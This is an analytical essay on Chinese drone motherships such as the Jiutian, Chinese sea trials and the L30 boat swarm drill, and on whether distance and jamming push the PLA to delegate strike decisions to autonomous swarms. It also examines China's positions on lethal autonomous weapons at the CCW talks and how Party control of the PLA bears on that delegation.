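
CETC's Atlas trucks can attack only what their drones can reach from land. A mothership removes that limit by carrying the drones most of the way, but it takes them further from the officers who command them. An enemy can jam a long radio link, which gives the PLA a reason to make distant swarms more autonomous.

By early December 2026, China had flown a large mothership aircraft and launched a stealth drone from a warship. No public report appears to show either the aircraft or the ship launching a swarm.

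### The Jiutian

The aircraft maker AVIC first showed the Jiutian ("High Sky"), an uncrewed jet, at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. TWZ's *New Heavyweight Chinese Jet Drone Looks To Be A Swarm Mothership* said it might be a mock-up and cited reports of a take-off weight of 10 tons. AVIC now gives a maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes and a payload of 6 tonnes. According to *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* (Zhao, 2025), the aircraft has a wingspan of 25 metres and can climb to 15 kilometres and fly for 12 hours or 7,000 kilometres.

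The Jiutian first flew on 11 December 2025, from Pucheng in Shaanxi province, later than the Chinese press had predicted. In May 2025, Euronews' *China's new 'drone mothership' expected to launch for first test flight* (2025) cited CCTV as saying that a test flight would take place within days, and DroneXL (2025) expected a first mission by the end of June. Before the December flight, at least one outside analysis, Grey Dynamics' *Jiu Tian*, described the flight expected in June as if it had happened.

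The December flight was short. Zhao reports that engineers tested the overall design and basic flight performance. In *China's Jiutian drone swarm-launching UAV conducts first flight*, Kadidal describes CCTV footage of the aircraft taking off, flying over the airbase with its wheels down, and landing. The aircraft had the same number, 004, as the one at the 2024 airshow, so the exhibit was probably a real aircraft.

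It is unclear whether the PLA wants the Jiutian. Euronews reported that the PLA air force would deploy it, but The Aviationist (2025) found little sign of PLA interest and suggested that AVIC might mainly want to export it. TWZ's *China's High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025) noted that an official PLA account on X promoted the aircraft for cargo, disaster relief and mapping on the day of its first flight. Those are odd roles to emphasize for a weapon the air force is about to adopt, but they are useful for selling an aircraft abroad.

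### Where the figure of 100 drones comes from

The claim that a Jiutian can carry 100 drones dates back at least to publicity in May 2025, when Euronews wrote that the aircraft could release "up to 100 smaller drones at a time". Euronews cited CCTV in the same sentence, but it is unclear whether CCTV supplied the number or only the news of the test flight. TWZ's report on the 2024 airshow described a section of the fuselage labelled as a "hive module" but did not give a number of drones.

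The figure grew slightly in December 2025, when Zhao wrote in China Daily that the bay could hold "as many as over 100" loitering munitions or small attack drones. Zhao attributed other details of the design to AVIC but gave no source for this figure. Honrada (2026) later repeated "more than 100" in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision*. These reports all seem to rest on Chinese publicity, and none describes anyone loading 100 drones into the aircraft.

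A Jiutian could carry 100 drones within its 6-tonne payload if each drone, with its share of the racks and release equipment, weighed no more than 60 kilograms. That is enough for small loitering munitions, but not for the drones some Chinese engineers want for a major war. *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) recommends folding-wing drones with a take-off weight of more than 150 kilograms, and a Jiutian could lift no more than 40 of those.

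Zhang and Dong were planning for drones that fly a long distance from a box launcher and therefore need room for fuel. A mothership carries its drones most of the way, so they can be smaller. But the smaller they are, the closer the mothership has to come to the target before releasing them.

### Whether it has released a swarm

The Jiutian does not appear to have released a swarm in flight. TWZ illustrated such a release with a computer rendering from Chinese state television. The Aviationist describes a concept video that CCTV showed in May 2025, in which several Jiutians release hundreds of small drones that overwhelm American aircraft carriers and clear the way for missiles.

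A much smaller Chinese mothership has released a drone in flight. The company Zhongtian Feilong tested the aircraft, which takes off vertically and carries nine drones folded under its belly, according to the Indian think tank CCAS. Murray and Dominguez's *Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong unveils UAV ‘mothership’* reproduces a frame of the release from the company's video. Going from nine drones to 100 is mostly an engineering problem, but a jet flies much faster, and its drones have to unfold their wings in rougher air without hitting each other.

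Large Chinese drones have also dropped cargo. In November 2026, the arms maker Norinco announced that its 7-tonne LUCA had completed an automatic airdrop. Global Times' *China's 7-ton-class logistics drone completes airdrop test, advancing intelligent delivery capabilities* (2026) reported that a ground station monitored the whole flight and that the data links stayed stable. Dropping a crate by parachute is far easier than releasing drones that must then find each other and form a network.

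### Who would command the Jiutian's drones

The fullest Chinese description of how people would control the swarm comes from Sun Dezhi (2025), a member of a numbered PLA unit, in Science and Technology Daily's *“九天”的“杀手锏”藏不住了* ("The Jiutian's Trump Card Can No Longer Stay Hidden"). Sun describes a human-in-the-loop system in which the Jiutian would relay signals between the small drones and operators in the rear, who would watch the front in real time, study the reconnaissance data and give orders.

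Sun's article shows that a PLA author could promote the Jiutian as a way of keeping people in contact with a distant swarm. Sun wrote it for a popular science page, so it is not evidence of doctrine. It also does not specify that operators would approve each strike, and with 100 drones they would probably have to approve targets in groups.

Other descriptions give the aircraft a larger role. *China's 16-tonne 'drone mothership' makes first flight* (Gong, 2025), published by the state broadcaster CGTN, describes it as able to "deploy and manage" a swarm. "Manage" might mean that the Jiutian relays an officer's orders or that its software assigns the targets.

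Sun gives the Chinese name of the payload bay as 异构蜂巢任务舱, a "heterogeneous hive mission bay", and explains that "heterogeneous" refers to a mix of drone types. TWZ read the English label on the fuselage as "Isomerism Hive Module", apparently a mistranslation. The Aviationist read it as "Immersion Hive Module" and suggested that it could refer to software for autonomous attacks, similar to the American program Hivemind. But the name describes the cargo and is not evidence that the swarm can attack without orders.

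### What PLA writers expect of motherships

*无人机母机* ("Drone Motherships"; Liu Fan and Liu Han, 2026), a long article, appeared in PLA Daily on 8 July 2026 and also on the PLA's news site. It defines a mothership as an uncrewed aircraft that can carry, release, control and recover other drones. It discusses American, Turkish, Ukrainian and Singaporean examples but not the Jiutian, which had flown seven months earlier. PLA writers often use foreign weapons to discuss ideas that also concern their own forces, so the omission is not a sign that Liu and Liu thought the Jiutian unimportant.

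They expect motherships to develop from transport aircraft into hubs that also relay signals and command the drones. A mothership would release its drones from outside the range of enemy air defences and then serve as their "signal tower", keeping them in contact across difficult terrain or through heavy interference. With enough computing power on board, it could also combine intelligence from several services and work as a command centre in near real time. They do not specify whether people or software would make the decisions there.

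They acknowledge that a mothership needs stealth, endurance and protection against jamming, which raise its price and take up room that could hold drones. They put the cost of one American MQ-20A at more than 10 million dollars. Loaded with dozens of loitering munitions, it would be worth about as much as a light fighter. This weakens the usual argument for swarms, that the attacker can afford to lose cheap drones.

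Recovering drones in the air is harder still. In 2021, after several failures, the American Gremlins project caught one small drone with a C-130 transport aircraft in nearly ideal conditions. According to the PLA Daily article, nobody yet has a system that can reliably recover drones in the air during heavy fighting. Until someone builds one, most drones released far from home will not return.

The paper also lists the control of large swarms under heavy jamming as an unsolved problem worldwide. The bottlenecks it identifies are communication within the swarm, the division of tasks as the battle changes, and group decisions by AI. According to the paper, no mature method exists to stop a swarm from running out of control or hitting friendly forces. It also warns that the swarm might strike civilian buildings or people if a communication link or the controlling AI fails.

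This view is more cautious than the one CETC's engineers gave on television, when they spoke of drones that finish a mission with no signal. The engineers saw a lost link as a condition that a good swarm should overcome, while the PLA Daily article treats it as one of the ways a swarm kills the wrong people. Both could be right, since a swarm may carry on effectively after losing contact and still attack the wrong target.

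### Trials at sea

Reports about Chinese "drone carriers" often group together vessels that have done very different things. Only one of the sea trials below involved a swarm, which consisted of boats rather than aircraft.

| Vessel or craft | Date | What Chinese organisers showed | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| L30 uncrewed boats | March 2026 | Several boats patrolling and surrounding a mock intruder | A swarm, if the published account is right |
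| GJ-21 drone on the warship *Sichuan* | October 2026 | A take-off and a landing | A single aircraft |
| Cargo ship *Zhong Da 79* | December 2025 to July 2026 | A catapult and drones on deck in a shipyard | A platform |
| Training catamaran | 2021 | The finished hull, and a model with five small drone helicopters | A platform |
| *Zhu Hai Yun* | Launched in 2022 | A research ship designed to carry drones | A platform |
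| Uncrewed trimaran | December 2026 | The ship in harbour, and a model with containers of weapons | A platform |

None of the reports on these vessels describes an armed aerial swarm taking off from a PLA warship. The PLA could have tried it in private, but its media have publicised much smaller achievements at sea.

The closest demonstration to a ship-launched swarm is the GJ-21 stealth drone's flight from the *Sichuan*, a Type 076 amphibious assault ship with a built-in electromagnetic catapult. *China says stealth attack drone makes first takeoff, landing on amphibious ship* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reported the drone's first take-off from and landing on the ship, which state media called a breakthrough. Trevithick (2026), in *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076*, wrote that signs of preparation had been growing for more than a year. Landing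 a stealth drone on a ship is difficult, but a single aircraft does not have to divide tasks with other drones, as a swarm does.

The cargo ship attracted more attention than its tests justified. *Chinese Cargo Ship Converted To Launch Advanced Combat Drones Emerges* (Rogoway, 2026) describes four trucks locked together on the deck to form a catapult, with a drone ready at the back. A few days earlier, the ship had carried about 60 missile launch cells, of which 24 remained. Rogoway thought the drones might be mock-ups and the display might be meant partly for foreign observers. The ship could not recover the drones, and nobody had shown that the catapult would work on a rolling deck.

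Six months later its developer, the Beijing Institute of Technology, posted a video of the catapult in use. *Could China's containerised aircraft launcher reshape rules of modern warfare?* (Liu, 2026) reports that three trucks joined up on what looked like an airfield runway and launched one propeller-driven drone. The launch showed that the catapult works on land with one fairly simple drone. Another scene showed workers loading the equipment onto the *Zhong Da 79*. The post later seems to have disappeared.

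The missile maker CASIC built the catamaran for a different purpose, to play the enemy in exercises. TWZ's *China Built A Mothership For Training Its Forces* (2021) describes a display at the 2021 Zhuhai airshow that presented the ship as part of a "Blue Army" system, the PLA's name for a mock opponent. Its drone helicopters could imitate a swarm, a salvo of missiles or an electronic attack. TWZ thought the ship might also be a step towards one that launches swarms in combat. That is plausible, since crews who send up drones to test a destroyer's defences also learn how to attack a destroyer. But nobody has to approve a strike when a swarm only imitates an attack, so the PLA would learn little from the ship about approving real strikes.

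The trimaran, a narrow ship with an extra hull on each side, was the newest vessel at the time of the December 2026 airshow. It is about 55 metres long and was docked in Zhuhai for the show. *China's Mysterious Trimaran Is An Ultra-Modular Uncrewed Arsenal Ship* (Rogoway, 2026) bases most of its description on a model also displayed there. One of the model's containers has dozens of small launch cells, which Rogoway thinks are probably for drones. If so, the ship could one day launch a swarm with no crew on board, and so no officer near the launcher who could refuse to fire.

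Honrada reports that another platform, a hull about 200 metres long under construction in Shanghai, may carry up to four very large underwater drones. Chinese officials have not commented on it, and it may have a civilian purpose.

### The L30 drill

The drill off Zhuhai is the best public evidence of Chinese uncrewed vessels working as a group at sea. Army Recognition's *China tests first autonomous maritime drone swarm* (2026) describes boats 7.5 metres long, with a top speed of 35 knots and a range of more than 300 nautical miles. The drill ran as follows:

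1. The boats left without crews and followed planned routes to a patrol area.
2. Each boat searched its own sector with radar and cameras.
3. When a mock intruder entered the area, the boats left their sectors and approached it from several directions.
4. They closed in together, blocking its ways out, to force it to stop.

People authorised the mission but did not have to steer each boat. According to Army Recognition, software assigned the roles, calculated the routes and judged whether a contact needed intercepting. If so, the boats identified and chose the target as well as dividing up the work. Film of the drill could not confirm this, because one computer ashore might have directed all the boats.

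It is not known who ran the drill. Army Recognition took its pictures from CCTV and attributed the exercise to China, without naming a navy unit, a coast guard force or a company. The drill would suggest that the PLA is willing to let software pick out an intruder if the navy organised it, but it was a sales demonstration if a manufacturer did.

The boats did not open fire, but the concept includes ramming. Ramming a fishing boat could kill its crew, so the decision to ram is a form of strike approval. A boat that spots an intruder 5 kilometres away needs more than four and a half minutes to reach it at top speed, which gives an officer ample time to look at a picture and decide. A navy would therefore leave the decision to software only for convenience or because it expected to lose the link.

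### Whether distance forces the PLA to delegate

The argument from distance can be set out in four steps:

1. Many of the targets that matter to the PLA, such as American ships and airbases, are far from its operators.
2. Orders have to reach the drones over long radio links, and an enemy can jam these or destroy the relays that carry them.
3. A swarm that needs approval for each strike can do nothing once the link fails.
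4. So the PLA must let the swarm choose and attack targets by itself, or accept that it will often fail.

The Aviationist makes part of this case when it writes that autonomous software would be a great advantage under heavy jamming in a fight against the United States. Delay has little to do with the argument, since a radio signal crosses 1,000 kilometres in about three milliseconds. An officer far from the battle can answer almost as quickly as one nearby, unless jamming blocks the signal.

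**Relays.** The curve of the Earth limits direct radio contact between a ground station and a low-flying drone. The approximate limit, with heights in metres, is:

range in kilometres = 4.1 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other)

An antenna on a 20-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 60 kilometres away, while a relay aircraft at 15 kilometres, the Jiutian's ceiling, can reach it from about 540 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait averages about 180 kilometres in width, so a relay could stay over the Chinese mainland and still have line of sight to drones over much of the strait. In a war over Taiwan, the conflict for which the PLA is mainly preparing, distance alone would not cut operators off from their drones.

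Jamming could cut the link between the Jiutian and the drones it relays signals to. If the transmitters and antennas are alike, a jammer 10 kilometres from the drones reaches them 400 times more strongly than a relay 200 kilometres away. Moving the relay to within 50 kilometres reduces the jammer's advantage to 25 times. Antennas that point up at the relay, and radios that keep changing frequency, can offset some of the remaining advantage. But the Jiutian is large and slow and lacks stealth, as Grey Dynamics points out, so bringing it closer makes it easier to shoot down. If it were shot down, the PLA would lose its link to every drone that depended on it.

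Communicating with drones is harder when the target is far out in the Pacific. Guam is about 3,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, well beyond the reach of a single relay, so operators would need satellites or a chain of aircraft. Each additional link gives an enemy another place to break the connection. The Jiutian has a dome on its nose that is consistent with equipment for communicating beyond the horizon, according to TWZ.

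A mothership's short link to its drones keeps a human in charge of strikes only if an officer is on board the mothership or still in contact with it. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Chinese media showed the GJ-11 stealth drone flying with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters in November 2026. The J-16 has two seats, so one officer could supervise drones while the other flies. This would work fairly well for a few large drones, because the person who approves the strike travels with them.

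The PLA also credits its operators with strikes by such drones. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) reported that two human operators scored a hit in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. But operators cannot give 100 cheap drones the attention that these two gave one expensive aircraft.

If the uncrewed Jiutian lost its link to its human operators, its own software could assign every target. The swarm would look well controlled because each drone would wait for an order before attacking, but no human would have approved the strikes, just as if each drone had chosen its own target.

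An officer can approve a runway, fuel depot or fixed radar as a target before the mothership takes off, and the drones then need no link to attack it. Honrada lists exposed American airbases in the Pacific, which are also fixed, among the Jiutian's possible targets. The fourth step of the argument fails for such targets because the PLA could attack them at any distance without letting the drones choose what to strike, although its information might be hours old.

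Unlike fixed targets, ships can move while the drones are on their way. If an officer approves an attack on a warship when the drones are released and the link to them then fails, the ship could sail away from its position at release in any direction at 55 kilometres an hour.

| Distance at release | Speed of the drones | Flight time | Area in which the ship could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 150 km/h | 40 minutes | About 4,200 km² |
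| 50 km | 150 km/h | 20 minutes | About 1,060 km² |
| 100 km | 600 km/h | 10 minutes | About 260 km² |

In the slowest case, the drones have to search an area nearly four times the size of Hong Kong and pick out the target from the ships they find. Only the distance from the release point to the target matters here. A Jiutian could carry its drones for 3,000 kilometres, send a last picture to an officer by satellite, and release them only after the officer approved the target. The swarm would then be out of contact no longer than one launched from a truck at the same distance from the target.

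The PLA could also shorten the search by using faster drones. The expendable jets that AVIC showed at Zhuhai in December 2026 fly at about the speed in the table's last row. They would probably be heavier, so a mothership could carry fewer of them.

The safest instruction for a drone that loses its link is to return home, but small drones released far out at sea cannot do that. They lack the fuel to reach land, and the mothership has no reliable way to catch them. A commander who orders them to hold fire without a signal therefore accepts losing all of them whenever the jamming works. If the same order is given over land, close to the launch truck, crews can collect the drones and reuse them.

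Distance creates pressure to write broader attack orders. The PLA could order the drones to ditch in the sea, but a commander who has spent the price of a light fighter on one sortie, and who may get no second chance at an aircraft carrier, would be strongly tempted to permit attacks on any large warship inside a marked area. A carrier is easier to recognise than an army truck, but the same area may also contain an American supply ship, a Japanese destroyer and a neutral tanker. The officer who signs the order has to decide in advance how certain the software's identification must be before it attacks.

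## China's official limits on autonomous weapons

An officer who signs a broad attack order for a swarm must obey the laws of war. China has told other governments that it would also accept a ban on some autonomous weapons. It has said this mainly in Geneva, at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting arms that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

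China already supported a binding agreement in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). At the April 2018 talks, the Chinese delegation told Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, that China supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. The United States, Russia, Britain and France rejected negotiations on new law at the same meeting, leaving China as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not.

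A ban only on the use of autonomous weapons would let the PLA design, test and stockpile them, so other governments would have no violation to detect until a war began.

### The five features

China set out its definition in a 2018 position paper and reused it, with small changes of wording, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The 2022 paper gives five features of an "unacceptable" weapon:

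- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

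In 2018 China defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one with all of these features, so new rules would not have applied to a weapon that lacked even one. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, called this a very narrow definition with many exclusions.

In the broader 2022 version, China proposed that governments prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but must always stay under human control. People must be able to suspend acceptable weapons "at any time", and the weapons must comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Each country would choose its own regulatory measures.

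China suggested the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model for the ban. That protocol forbids countries from using or transferring such lasers but not from developing or building them, so the 2022 proposal is consistent with what the delegates said in 2018.

### Why it matters that all five must be present

The 2022 paper proposes banning only weapons "with all of the five characteristics". A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which gives 16 combinations. The proposed ban covers one of these, while a ban on lethal weapons with at least one of the other four would cover 15.

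China's proposed ban applies only to weapons that evolve during use. It would not cover a swarm released over a city to kill everyone it found, with no human control and no means of recall, if the swarm's software stayed the same throughout the flight. The attack would still be a war crime under existing law, which also forbids any weapon that nobody can aim at a military target. A ban that applies only to indiscriminate weapons therefore adds little to existing law.

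Chinese swarms may also all lack evolution, since CETC still listed learning during operations as unsolved in September 2026. But a strict reader might count training against simulated opponents as learning from an environment. China left room for such disputes by inviting "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution.

Autonomy is also hard to define. If "the entire process" includes the order to launch, a human has always intervened and no weapon is fully autonomous. If the process begins only after launch, many existing missiles would count as autonomous in this sense.

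The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, also reads the five features as cumulative. Under that reading, an autonomous weapon that lacks any one of them is allowed as long as people have an "appropriate" role. China's text gives some support for a looser reading, because it introduces the features with "including but not limited to" and does not say that every weapon with only four is acceptable. The open list adds little to that support, however, because if a weapon must have every listed feature to be banned, each addition makes the ban narrower.

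In 2022, seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed a simpler test than China's. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* describes their plan to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. This test is also narrow, because few commanders would admit to having no chain of command, but it does not require the weapon to learn or kill indiscriminately.

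### Three swarms under China's wording

The table applies the 2022 wording to three hypothetical swarms of armed drones. Their software recognises missile launchers or radars and does not change in flight.

| Feature | Swarm with a halt command | Swarm that has lost contact | Swarm limited to one approved target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present | Present | Present |
| Autonomy | Absent if the operator intervenes; otherwise arguable | Present, unless the launch order counts as intervention | Arguable, because a human chose the target |
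| Impossibility of termination | Absent | Present while the link is down | Present only if nobody can recall the drones |
| Indiscriminate killing | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Evolution | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Inside the proposed ban? | No | No | No |
| "Acceptable"? | Yes, if it obeys the laws of war | Not while the link is down | Yes, if people can suspend the attack |

All three would remain lawful under the proposed ban. Only the swarm with a halt command clearly meets China's description of an acceptable weapon, and it could do so with very little human control. China requires that people be able to suspend the weapon, but not that they have enough time or imagery to judge whether to do so. An operator watching 96 drones as dots on a map would meet this requirement with a button that recalls them.

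A swarm that has lost contact with its operators is hard to classify under China's proposal. It is also the case most relevant to a war over Taiwan, where jamming would probably be heavy. If the link fails while drones are searching a marked area for launchers, nobody can suspend them, so they do not fit the description of an acceptable weapon. They are not banned either, because they attack only what their software labels as a launcher. That means they are not indiscriminate in China's sense, even if the software sometimes mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher. China proposed only these two categories and gave no rule for weapons that fit neither.

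The swarm with one approved target is the easiest to justify, and it resembles the Atlas test, in which people chose the target beforehand. If the drones cannot be recalled, they would also count as unacceptable under a literal reading of China's paper, as would any cruise missile that keeps flying without a data link. China probably did not intend this, since it asks governments in the same paper to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones.

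China also asked governments to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. A swarm built to destroy radars could therefore face lighter rules than one built to attack soldiers, even though destroying a radar could also kill its crew.

### Votes at the United Nations

China has avoided opposing UN resolutions on autonomous weapons outright, but it has not always supported them. In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5. China was one of eight countries that abstained, along with Iran, Israel and North Korea, according to the UN record. The resolution mainly stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General for a report, so supporting it would have committed China to very little.

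The resolutions then became more demanding. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026, the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to advance to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China was not among them, so it voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

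In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement to the First Committee that backed negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and called the CCW the most appropriate place for the talks. China can block any agreement there and can itself judge whether conditions are mature.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted the following month, is vaguer. It supports further expert discussions and "substantive progress as soon as possible", but does not repeat the call for a binding instrument or mention the five features. It advocates a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs", and gives more space to clearing landmines than to autonomous weapons.

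### The 2026 review conference

In September 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards treaty talks. China is a party to the convention and did not block the text.

The parties then met in Geneva from 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the final night. By two in the morning, the draft no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but it still included a mandate for experts to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had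 been removed by half past three.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Activists mainly criticized these two countries, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

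None of these accounts names China among the countries that blocked the stronger text, but this is weak evidence that China wanted it, because once Russia had refused, China could keep its record of supporting a treaty without having to accept one.

### Military AI summits and nuclear weapons

China has become less cooperative at the international summits on military AI. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, although about 60 countries did. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries present, 35 backed a declaration, but China and the United States declined. All three documents were voluntary, so legal obligations cannot explain why China declined to endorse the last two.

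China has been more specific about nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. A year later, the UN First Committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China was not among the eight opponents listed by Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

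The Lima statement is not a treaty, and neither leader specified how much of the pre-launch warning and planning AI could handle. It is also a poor guide to swarms, because a decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and belongs to a country's top leader, who is unlikely to want to delegate it, while a swarm commander may face dozens of targets in a few minutes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2024 that weapon systems using AI "should remain under human control" but, like Rong and Hu, did not specify what kind of control it meant.

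### Self-interest or fear of losing control

China may have taken these positions because it wants a ban that would put reputational pressure on other countries without restricting its own programmes. The five-feature test is the best evidence for this. A government that feared weapons nobody could stop would presumably want to ban them for that reason alone, whether or not they also killed indiscriminately and could learn. China also objected in 2022 that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

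In May 2018, a month after the Chinese delegates backed a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, CETC announced its contest for swarms that operate without human intervention, which is close to China's own description of full autonomy. The contest still complied with the delegates' position because it involved only development. It also penalized swarms for hitting decoys, which discouraged indiscriminate attacks.

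The other explanation is that Chinese officials fear losing control and want real limits. An online essay, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes a study in the Chinese Journal of International Politics that supports both views. The study found that China's definition sets a very high threshold. But the Chinese delegates interviewed for the study did not consider the definition narrow, and they expected weapons with no human oversight to arrive soon. If they were sincere, they believed the ban would cover weapons that would soon be built.

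PLA authors have expressed similar fears in writing meant for domestic readers rather than foreign governments. The July 2026 PLA Daily article on motherships warned that nobody has a mature method of stopping a swarm from getting out of control.

China also argued in 2022 that starting with a narrow ban was practical, because a broader discussion would make any outcome harder to reach. The 2026 conference partly supports this argument, since Russia would not accept even a text that left the instrument's legal force open. But if the major powers accept a narrow ban because it requires them to give up nothing, it would not make their swarms any safer.

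The two explanations are compatible, because officials may sincerely fear a weapon that escapes all control while believing that the PLA's own swarms never will. Self-interest better explains what the proposal would do, since China could sign it and keep every swarm the PLA has shown in public. The interviews and the PLA warnings are better evidence of what some officials believe, but China has not offered a limit that would require it to give anything up.

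China could offer a binding limit at the talks in 2027 and 2028. For example, it could agree that an armed swarm must break off its attack when its operators can no longer stop it. That would make the words "at any time" in China's 2022 paper binding, and the PLA would have to give up the swarms that are most useful when communications are jammed.

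## How Party control could slow or hasten delegation

The Chinese Communist Party could order the PLA, without waiting for a treaty, to build swarms that abandon an attack if no human can call them off. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, Wirth (2025) writes that the need for a military loyal to the Party dominates Chinese defence policy. Because the Party is so attached to control, some foreign analysts expect it to keep strike authority away from machines, while others think it may come to trust software more than its own officers.

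### How the Party commands the armed forces

Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Every unit from the regiment up has a Party committee, whose standing committee of five or six leading members runs the unit day to day. These members decide all "major issues", including military affairs, personnel and logistics. A political commissar, the Party's representative in the unit, usually serves as the committee's secretary, with the commander as deputy.

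Smaller units, down to the company, also have political officers. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army assessment, describes a system in which the commander and political officer share responsibility for the unit. The political officer looks after morale and discipline and checks that the unit follows the Party's directives. Even submarines on patrol carry commissars who share command, according to Military Times' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025).

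Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that promotion in the PLA rewards discipline, reliability and respect for hierarchy. Officers therefore risk less by waiting for orders than by improvising, and they learn to refer decisions upwards.

Wirth writes that PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it, but that Xi's concentration of power in the commission's chairman works against this. The American research organisation RAND (2026) analysed Chinese military writings and found that some PLA researchers want mission command because they think future war will demand more of commanders. A researcher who co-wrote RAND work on the subject told Defense News, in comments carried by Military Times, that some units were trying mission command in exercises, but that it was unclear how widely the PLA was adopting it.

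Mission command gives subordinates much the same freedom that command by intervention gives drones. A commander who orders a company to stop a convoy relies on the captain's judgement, while one who gives a swarm the same order relies on its software. The PLA could give drones more freedom without giving subordinates more, or the reverse.

### The control argument

The argument that Party control will slow delegation runs as follows:

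1. The Party insists on controlling how the PLA uses force.
2. Groups of drones that choose their own targets behave in ways nobody can fully predict.
3. The Party does not give authority to anything it cannot predict.
4. So the PLA will withhold strike authority from swarms.

The commissars and committees are good evidence for the first premise, but the Party can control a war without controlling every shot. Once Xi has ordered a war, an attack on a single radar may not count as a major issue. Chen and Stewart judged that friction between autonomy and central control would be greater for systems with theatre-level effects, which could change a whole campaign, than for tactical ones. By that standard, autonomy should meet less resistance in a swarm sent against an air defence battery than in one sent against an American aircraft carrier, even if the drones and software are identical.

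The second premise has the most evidence behind it. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 had no listed affiliation or came from companies and ministries.

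Many of these authors did not trust the technology. They wrote that AI could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants, that nobody could explain its recommendations, and that losing control of it could escalate a conflict. Some pointed out that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Most of those who discussed AI's shortcomings doubted that militaries could yet use it responsibly and effectively.

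Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so the study cannot show how common such doubts are in the PLA. The search terms also paired AI with phrases such as "strategic stability" and "nuclear weapons", which favours authors who worry about escalation. Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of weaknesses, which is reasonable because Chinese authors can seldom criticise the PLA openly. But an engineer may recommend better sensors without thinking the present ones are bad. The articles also predate most of the progress in AI that now makes delegation tempting.

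A swarm can be predictable enough for a commander even if nobody knows which drone will hit which radar, as long as no drone can leave a marked area or attack anything else. These limits are more reliable when they are coordinates, which software can check exactly if its navigation works, than when they are descriptions such as "missile launcher", because the software may misidentify objects.

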